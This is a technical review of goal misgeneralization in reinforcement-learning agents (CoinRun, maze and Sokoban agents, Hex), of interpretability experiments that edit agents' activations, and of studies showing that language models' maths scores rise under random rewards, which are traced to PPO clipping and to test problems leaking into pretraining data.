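CoinRun's levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 of these levels, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else within reach. The agents still jumped over gaps and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

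An agent that stumbles into a buzzsaw on an unfamiliar level has failed in an ordinary way. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for agents that earn little reward in the new situation while still acting in a goal-directed way. To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

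The first sum is over possible goals $R$, and the second is over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to observations without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibilities of each goal or device. If the paths are on average more probable under the first sum, the policy counts as goal-directed.

They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the claim about CoinRun rests on observing the agents' behavior.

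The success rate alone would be a poor guide to the agent's goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. A simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often on its path. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding enemies and lava. They were promoting their company's remedy, but this comparison doesn't depend on it.

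When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the work, read the plot as showing that these failures became a third as common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could collect it anywhere.

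### Why unseen levels could not reveal the problem

By the usual standards, the agents had passed a demanding test. The reason it missed the problem can be set out in steps:

1. The generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end.
2. In every level it produces, an agent that heads for the coin and an equally skilled agent that heads for the end therefore collect the same reward.
3. The held-out levels come from the same generator.
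4. Average reward on held-out levels is therefore the same for both agents, however many levels there are.

The held-out levels separated agents that had memorized their training levels, which completed about 63 percent of new ones, from agents that had learned to play, which completed 99 percent. But they cannot show which of the two goals an agent pursues, because the completion rate is the same for both. Testing on a million levels instead of 10,000 would only estimate that rate more precisely.

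The argument does not predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, or that provide feedback more often. In CoinRun, "move right" is a very easy goal to learn.

It also applies only to measurements of behaviour. In the example of the lamp above the door, the two encoders produced identical numbers in every training room, so a researcher could not tell even their features apart. In CoinRun, a coin and a wall look different, so the network can represent them separately, and a researcher could remove the coin feature on ordinary levels. If the agent then completed far fewer levels, that would be evidence that it relied on seeing the coin. If it completed just as many, the result would be harder to interpret, because an agent that runs right until it sees a coin would keep running and still hit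 the coin at the end of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the second step a general form. For an intended goal $R$ and a proxy $\tilde R$, a level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy well.

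A few training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that always pursues the proxy can pass as fully trained if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall from perfect return that training tolerates. OpenAI's agent, for example, failed one level in 200. If the coin had been away from its usual place in one level in 200, an agent that missed all of those coins but played every other level perfectly would have had the same score.

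The theorem shows only that this can happen. To see when it does, the researchers trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Agents trained in the ordinary way went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough. So the 2 percent that worked well in CoinRun is not a general rule.

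The proposed remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and what the agent earned:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so regret-based training selects these distinguishing levels more and more often. When they made up 1 percent of the training levels, all the regret-based methods produced agents that found the cheese. But the methods usually have to estimate the best possible return, and in a harder game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. If the training levels include no distinguishing ones and the method cannot create any, it has none to select. The designers don't need to know the proxy in advance, but the reward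 must be correct in the unusual levels.

### Two proxies in one network

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. In Langosco and colleagues' network, the two share an encoder and have separate layers on top. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

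They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the agent reached the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, and the actor to move right. Walking through a wall is an unusual situation for the network, but the result is consistent enough to show that the actor and critic can learn different goals.

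This makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its value estimates. The OpenAI team's main attributions explained the critic's output, but the actor determines where the agent goes, so the agent does not necessarily move toward a feature that raises the value estimate.

The two groups also studied different networks. OpenAI's agent had a smaller network, trained for ten times as many steps on the original version of the game. Langosco and colleagues used a later version from Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. The features found in OpenAI's agent and the tests of the other agent's actor and critic therefore each describe only the agent studied. But jbkjr and Langosco did run OpenAI's published agent on levels with a moved coin, and report that it behaved like their own, running to the end unless it hit the coin by accident.

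Jacob Hilton, who led the OpenAI work, agreed in a comment that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also noted that the test used the Procgen version, which lacks the small squares in the corner of the screen that showed the agent's speed. The test therefore changed more than the coin's position, although the agent evidently still played well enough to reach the end.

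An agent can have a readable coin feature and still ignore coins. In training, a coin in view meant that the end was near, so the feature helped predict success whatever the agent was heading for. The OpenAI team had noticed a related ambiguity. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The predictions would be the same, but the attributions would differ.

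The moved coins also allowed a rough test of the diversity hypothesis. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the feature analysis on the changed levels, several features responded to coins instead of one, often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The hypothesis predicts this, since the coin's position had never varied in training. But the change of game version could also be responsible, and the two researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive.

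### Yellow gems and the choice of a random seed

Agents can also learn proxies other than position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to pursue a colour instead of a shape.

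Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate. They found that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems 20 percent of the time, so the original choice between them was not quite fair. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

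This seems to happen because screens encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, while a red line may be nearly invisible. An agent that relies on the red channel has the opposite problem. The channel an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change with the seed. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the channel explains much but not all of the behaviour.

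In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then had every agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs, many with shapes or colours it had never seen. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, and it would make little sense to speak of goals if they weren't. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted the favourite in 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

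Shape mattered more than colour here, unlike in the yellow gem experiment. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks. Image size may also contribute. Their agents saw 8-by-8 mazes at 128 by 128 pixels, or 16 pixels per square, while the largest mazes in the earlier experiment had fewer than three pixels per square.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each shape and colour a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version with a target of 2, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, cross already contributes 1, so black and cross each gain 0.5. The final values are 1 for red, 1.5 for cross and 0.5 for black.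 Red keeps its value although it no longer brings reward, and black has half the value it would have had if the agent had trained only on black crosses. The researchers observed both effects in their agents.

The full model also lets agents learn some features faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. With only 57 adjustable numbers, it fitted 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. But Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference. A training history may therefore predict what agents tend to pursue without determining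 what a particular agent will do.

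## Interventions on agents that play maze games, Sokoban and Hex

To find out which features produce an agent's choices, researchers have to change the features. OpenAI's CoinRun team did this by editing weights. Researchers who study maze and Sokoban agents have mostly edited activations, the numbers a network computes while the agent is playing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a candidate feature, either with a probe or by looking at activations for many inputs.
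2. Predict what the agent would do if the feature had a different value.
3. Change the feature inside the network, leave everything else alone, and watch the agent.
4. Make a control change of similar size to something else and compare the results.

The control matters because almost any large edit can lower performance. If a researcher edits the network's representation of the door's position and the robot only wanders, the edit may have damaged the network. The control edit shows how much disruption to expect from an edit of that size.

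### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes went toward the top right corner, and occasionally did neither.

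A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of these channels with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not affect where the mouse goes, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect it.

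The researchers checked this at the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action in 40 percent of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere and in 11 percent when it had been in the same place.

A control with 11 randomly chosen channels gave a less clear result. Swapping the cheese channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent across all the squares in 30 mazes when the cheese's location was random, and by 0.88 percent when it was the same. Swapping the random channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 percent, respectively. The cheese channels clearly matter more than the random ones, but most of their effect remained when the cheese's location did not change, so they must also carry other information, or the swap must disrupt the network in some other way. Mini and colleagues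 concede that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, but note that the average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

They also edited the activations by hand. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5 often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they computed

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

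where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of each correct move on the direct path to the target square and $t$ is the number of moves. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per move, so they overstate how reliably the mouse followed a whole path. At 0.647 per move, it would complete a ten-move path without a wrong turn about 1.3 percent of the time.

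Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The mouse was also harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner.

The edits support the claim that the policy uses the cheese's location, which is narrower than Mini and colleagues' claim that the channels represent a goal. In another experiment, the team measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the layer's activations, then subtracted that change while the mouse was moving. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese, and in many mazes it acted just as it did when there was no cheese. It would behave this way whether it no longer detected the cheese or still detected it but no longer pursued it.

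### What the network learned about the corner

Alexander Turner, who supervised the study, objects to the common summary that this network wants to reach the corner instead of the cheese, because it does not describe precisely what the network learned. The summary fits another of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which was trained with the cheese always in the top right square, so going there always earned the reward. The network studied here was trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, so a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, most of these training levels distinguished the two goals.

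Turner argues that the network learned several goals, whose influence depends on the situation. The mouse often stopped short of the corner, which also fits the simple summary poorly. It went all the way when the researchers added a "top-right vector", the network's activations on a maze with an open path to the extreme corner minus its activations on the original maze.

The main behavioural evidence comes from about 5,000 mazes with a decision square. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time:

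- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these was larger. Mini and colleagues emphasize the third, because the behavior of a mouse that planned the shortest route would depend on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. They suggest that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal of reaching it. But leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for the distance from the cheese to the corner. The coefficient for straight-line distance was also zero or had the opposite sign in four of the 13 networks they compared.

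These statistics support the claim that the mouse's choice depends on the maze's layout, but they don't establish that the network contains two separate goals. A network with the single goal of reaching the cheese could produce a similar pattern if it was bad at locating cheese outside the training region and, when it failed, headed for where the cheese had been during training.

A follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, found a feature that fits this description. In the training-like mazes, a high total activation of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. In mazes with the cheese placed elsewhere, when the channel was just as active at a decision square, the mouse still went up 95 percent of the time, but the cheese was in that direction only 39 percent of the time. The later layers apparently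 responded to the channel as before, even though it no longer tracked the cheese.

If the cheese is in the bottom right corner, a signal to go up should usually make the mouse less likely to find it, so removing the signal should help. In 1,000 such mazes, setting the channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. The experiment compared only the original and edited networks, so it doesn't rule out that zeroing an unrelated channel would also have helped.

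### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for simulating the effects of its actions. Its network has three layers with memory and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

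The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They looked for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". Linear probes predicted these concepts far better from the 32 numbers at the square than from the original observation. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

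Drawing the probes' predictions as arrows on the board made the plans visible. The decoded routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way, then changed to a longer route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans matched its later moves increasingly well.

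To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each square of the short route, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes with random weights, scaled to a similar length. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route, with standard deviations over five probes.

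| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors worked much better, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the features, but the random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's route in layer 3, their mean of 27.8 and standard deviation of 37.9 are possible only if at least one of the five random vectors succeeded on more than 60 percent of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid it, and these levels offer only one other route. The 200 levels of each kind were also rotations and reflections of 25 originals, so they are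 less varied than their number suggests.

### From probes to path channels

Working at about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test. They objected that most of Bush and colleagues' handmade levels do not require long-term planning, and they edited a similar agent on difficult standard levels. Bush and colleagues had added the same vector whatever the activations were. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations $h$ by just enough to raise the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

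$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If the score is 4 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit raises the score by 26, and if the score is already 35, the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table gives each probe's F1 and the percentage of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. The last column counts an edit as successful if it worked for any of the alternatives tried.

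| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked | Best alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box at each square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent at each square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

A probe could predict the agent's direction fairly well, but editing that prediction hardly affected what the agent did. Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent more than 90 percent of the time using a similar concept. However, they edited a whole route, repeated the edit at every step, and used levels where the agent could choose its path. Success rates from different tests of the same concept are therefore not directly comparable.

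Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels in the same kind of network without using probes. They found 59 that directly represented future movements of the agent or the boxes. For example, high activation of a "right" channel at a square means that a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased the stored values of a random 37 of the 59, which lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

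The paper concludes that probes find a predictive rather than a causal representation, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The success rates support this for the agent's moves, where edits to the channels succeed 53.2 percent of the time and edits based on the probe 20.7 percent. For the boxes, the rates are close, at 86.3 and 82.5 percent. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the probe figures match those from the earlier paper's hard levels, while the later paper generally uses medium ones.

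Once the researchers had identified the channels, they could read part of the planning method from the weights. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for a box, the more active one suppresses the other. Removing the weights between two competing directions left both routes active, as expected if those weights carry the suppression. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level.

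These results partly overturn a low-confidence conclusion from 2024, when the team found no sign that the network held several plans at once and chose between them. They had looked for an explicit estimate of each plan's value, but the network's preference for short routes comes from timing, because a shorter route usually connects a box to a target first.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's moves to newer Sokoban models. At first, the plan decoded from a four-layer model was more complete than the one decoded from a two-layer model, but the smaller model caught up within a few moves, and the two solved nearly the same share of levels. This fits the idea that the smaller model continues its planning from one move to the next, though the comparison relies on decoding.

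### Concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent, which combines a neural network with a tree search over possible future moves. They tested nine concepts that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

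For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on about 2,000 boards with and without the pattern. As a control, based on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They also built 100 boards per concept on which the agent had to use the concept or lose. For the two concepts that concern cells not worth filling, such as dead cells, which cannot affect the outcome, the agent had to avoid those cells for the rest of the game.

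By the end of training, the probes could detect the concepts and the agent could use all the helpful ones to win. Tests of 21 checkpoints from training showed that the agent's use of the concepts began to improve before the probes' detection of them did. This order makes sense because the tree search can find the right reply by looking ahead, even if the network does not yet recognize the pattern. The network trains to imitate the search's choices, so the concept can enter its features later. A behavioural test of the whole agent therefore does not prove that the network represents the concept.

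The agent still filled worthless cells in 25 percent of the relevant tests, but it may have learned the concept of a worthless cell anyway. Its training rewarded every win equally, however long the game took, so a wasted move did not reduce its reward if it still won. In one position that was already won, it played more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

Lovering and colleagues say they did not test whether an error in recognizing a concept leads to an error in using it. They also note that the agent could solve every position where it had to use a concept by interrupting an opponent who was about to win. Their results show that the agent encodes these concepts and plays as if it understood them, but only an edit like those in Sokoban could show that the encoding causes the play.

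### Edits that mislead

Even a successful edit can mislead researchers if it produces activations that never occur in normal play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though both original points were normal. The same can happen when researchers swap cheese channels between two real mazes.

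An edit that moves activations away from their normal range is harmless if that departure doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that normal inputs never use, which may happen to produce the predicted behaviour. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods moved activations out of their normal range. Their examples of misleading pathways are artificial, so they don't show how often real studies have this problem.

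Some edits to game-playing agents are more likely than others to push activations outside their normal range. In the Sokoban tests, large values of $\alpha$ could make the agent act at random. Some channels in the maze network never fall below about 20, so setting them to zero gives the later layers input they have never received. The test that erased the path channels' memory carried less of this risk, because the network immediately recomputed their activations from the current observation.

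Researchers can avoid the problem by changing the agent's situation instead of its activations. The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level, even though every step reduces its reward. If it circles to gain time for planning, forcing it to wait should make the circling unnecessary. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early circling disappeared.

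Editing the cheese channels redirected the mouse less well than real cheese did, probably because several parts of the network encode the cheese's location. But a weak effect can also mean that the edit was too small or that the edited feature was only correlated with the one the network uses. A feature may be in use even if an edit to it has no effect. Subtracting the top-right vector did not keep the mouse away from the corner, although adding it drew the mouse toward it.

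Researchers also usually find only the concepts they look for. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, and a probe for box pushes would not reveal what those channels do. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gives evidence of how much the choice of concepts matters. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the results of Bush and colleagues, whose paper Chung had co-written. The teams recovered 75.8 percent of the original findings on average. They were better at finding decodable concepts than at using them to steer the network, and they missed that it plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered only 6 to 19 percent, apparently because they started by probing for unsuitable concepts, which hampered their later experiments.

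## Language models whose scores rise under random rewards

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than a Sokoban agent, because its developers have pretrained it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model is the policy, and its actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it writes. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each solution whose final answer matches the known one and 0 to the rest. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the rewarded solutions more likely. A rising reward curve means the model is solving more of its training problems. Researchers also test the model on a benchmark of other problems, and its score there looks like the validation score that reinforcement learning usually lacks. When that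 score rises too, they tend to conclude that the model has learned to reason better.

### A coin flip as the reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this conclusion by replacing the correct reward with worse ones. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model with about 7 billion weights. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each reward.

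| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The commonest of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box the instructions ask for | 13.8 |

The random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain from the correct one. It is the clearest test because the other rewards carry some information. For example, a wrong majority answer may be close to the right one, so rewarding it can reinforce a mostly sound solution. When a coin flip decides the reward, the reward curve stays flat at about 0.5 whatever the model does, yet the benchmark score rises. The score rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was between 0.001 and 0.7, and stayed the same only when no solution earned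 a reward.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with the format and incorrect rewards. Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed flat or got worse with these rewards, and OLMo 2 made large gains only with the correct one. Two published training methods that need few or no correct answers matched the gains from the correct reward on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Many papers on RLVR had drawn their conclusions mainly or entirely from Qwen models.

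### A habit from pretraining

A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems in some sense. Shao and colleagues found one likely reason in its habit of writing Python code. In 65.0 percent of its MATH-500 answers, the model wrote a short program and then wrote down what it expected the program to print, since it had no way of running it. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time and answers without it 28.0 percent. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.)

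Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. If the accuracy of answers with code and of answers without it had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 of the 21.4 points gained. Shao and colleagues attribute 58.3 percent of the gain, averaged over the different rewards, to problems on which the model switched from words to code.

Shao and colleagues also changed the coding habit directly. Making the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent, as one would expect of a model without a useful coding habit. They also tested the opposite by withholding the reward from any answer that contained code. The format reward then stopped helping. The incorrect reward still helped, as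 much as before on MATH-500 but less on harder benchmarks. Code is therefore only part of the explanation. They mention less repetitive answers as another change that may help.

With the correct reward, however, code use rose at first and then fell while the model's accuracy in plain words improved. This suggests that the model was also learning something it could not learn from the random reward.

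### Why random rewards have a direction

The coding habit helps explain which answers improved, but a coin flip should push the model in no particular direction. The training algorithm in these experiments was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO. It compares the reward $R_i$ of each solution with the other rewards for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

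GRPO makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If most of the solutions that random rewards favor are correct, so are most of the ones they penalize, and the two effects cancel. The correctness of the rewarded solutions therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

The imbalance seems to come from clipping, the safeguard that PPO uses against sudden policy changes. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. With random rewards, the average push on the token is proportional to

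$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is positive and $\epsilon$ is the clipping limit, for example 0.2. A token whose probability has drifted down by more than 20 percent gets a push up, and one that has drifted up by more than 20 percent gets a push down. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point out what this means for a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. A rise of 20 percent would take it to 1.02, which is impossible, so the downward push never comes. The same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can get a push in either direction. Random rewards therefore tend to make the model more certain of what it was already nearly certain to write.

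When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer increased code use or reliably raised the score, though individual runs still improved or got worse by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in June 2025, but in a February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation and state that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements."

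*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Lower entropy makes the model produce its most probable solutions more often. This helps if those solutions are good, but the model can also end up repeating poor ones, so the paper does not regard entropy as a replacement for a real reward.

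### Test problems in the pretraining data

The model's most confident tokens may include answers it has memorized. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0 percent correctly. These results are hard to explain unless many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

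Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with up to 20 steps each. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and kept 300 for testing, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step ones. The answers have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never pay out. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, they used

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+c},\,1\right)$$

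where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75, and one that is off by 10 earns about 0.5.

The model improved steadily with this reward. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance quickly collapsed when the researchers reversed the reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked test problems are the main reason random rewards appear to work on Qwen.

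They have strong evidence for the leak but weaker evidence that it is the main cause. The new problems require little besides long arithmetic, so a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them even if nothing has leaked. New competition problems are a fairer comparison, and Shao and colleagues had used some. On AIME 2024, a contest whose problems Qwen could partly complete from memory, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is more recent than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits the leak explanation, but each contest has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

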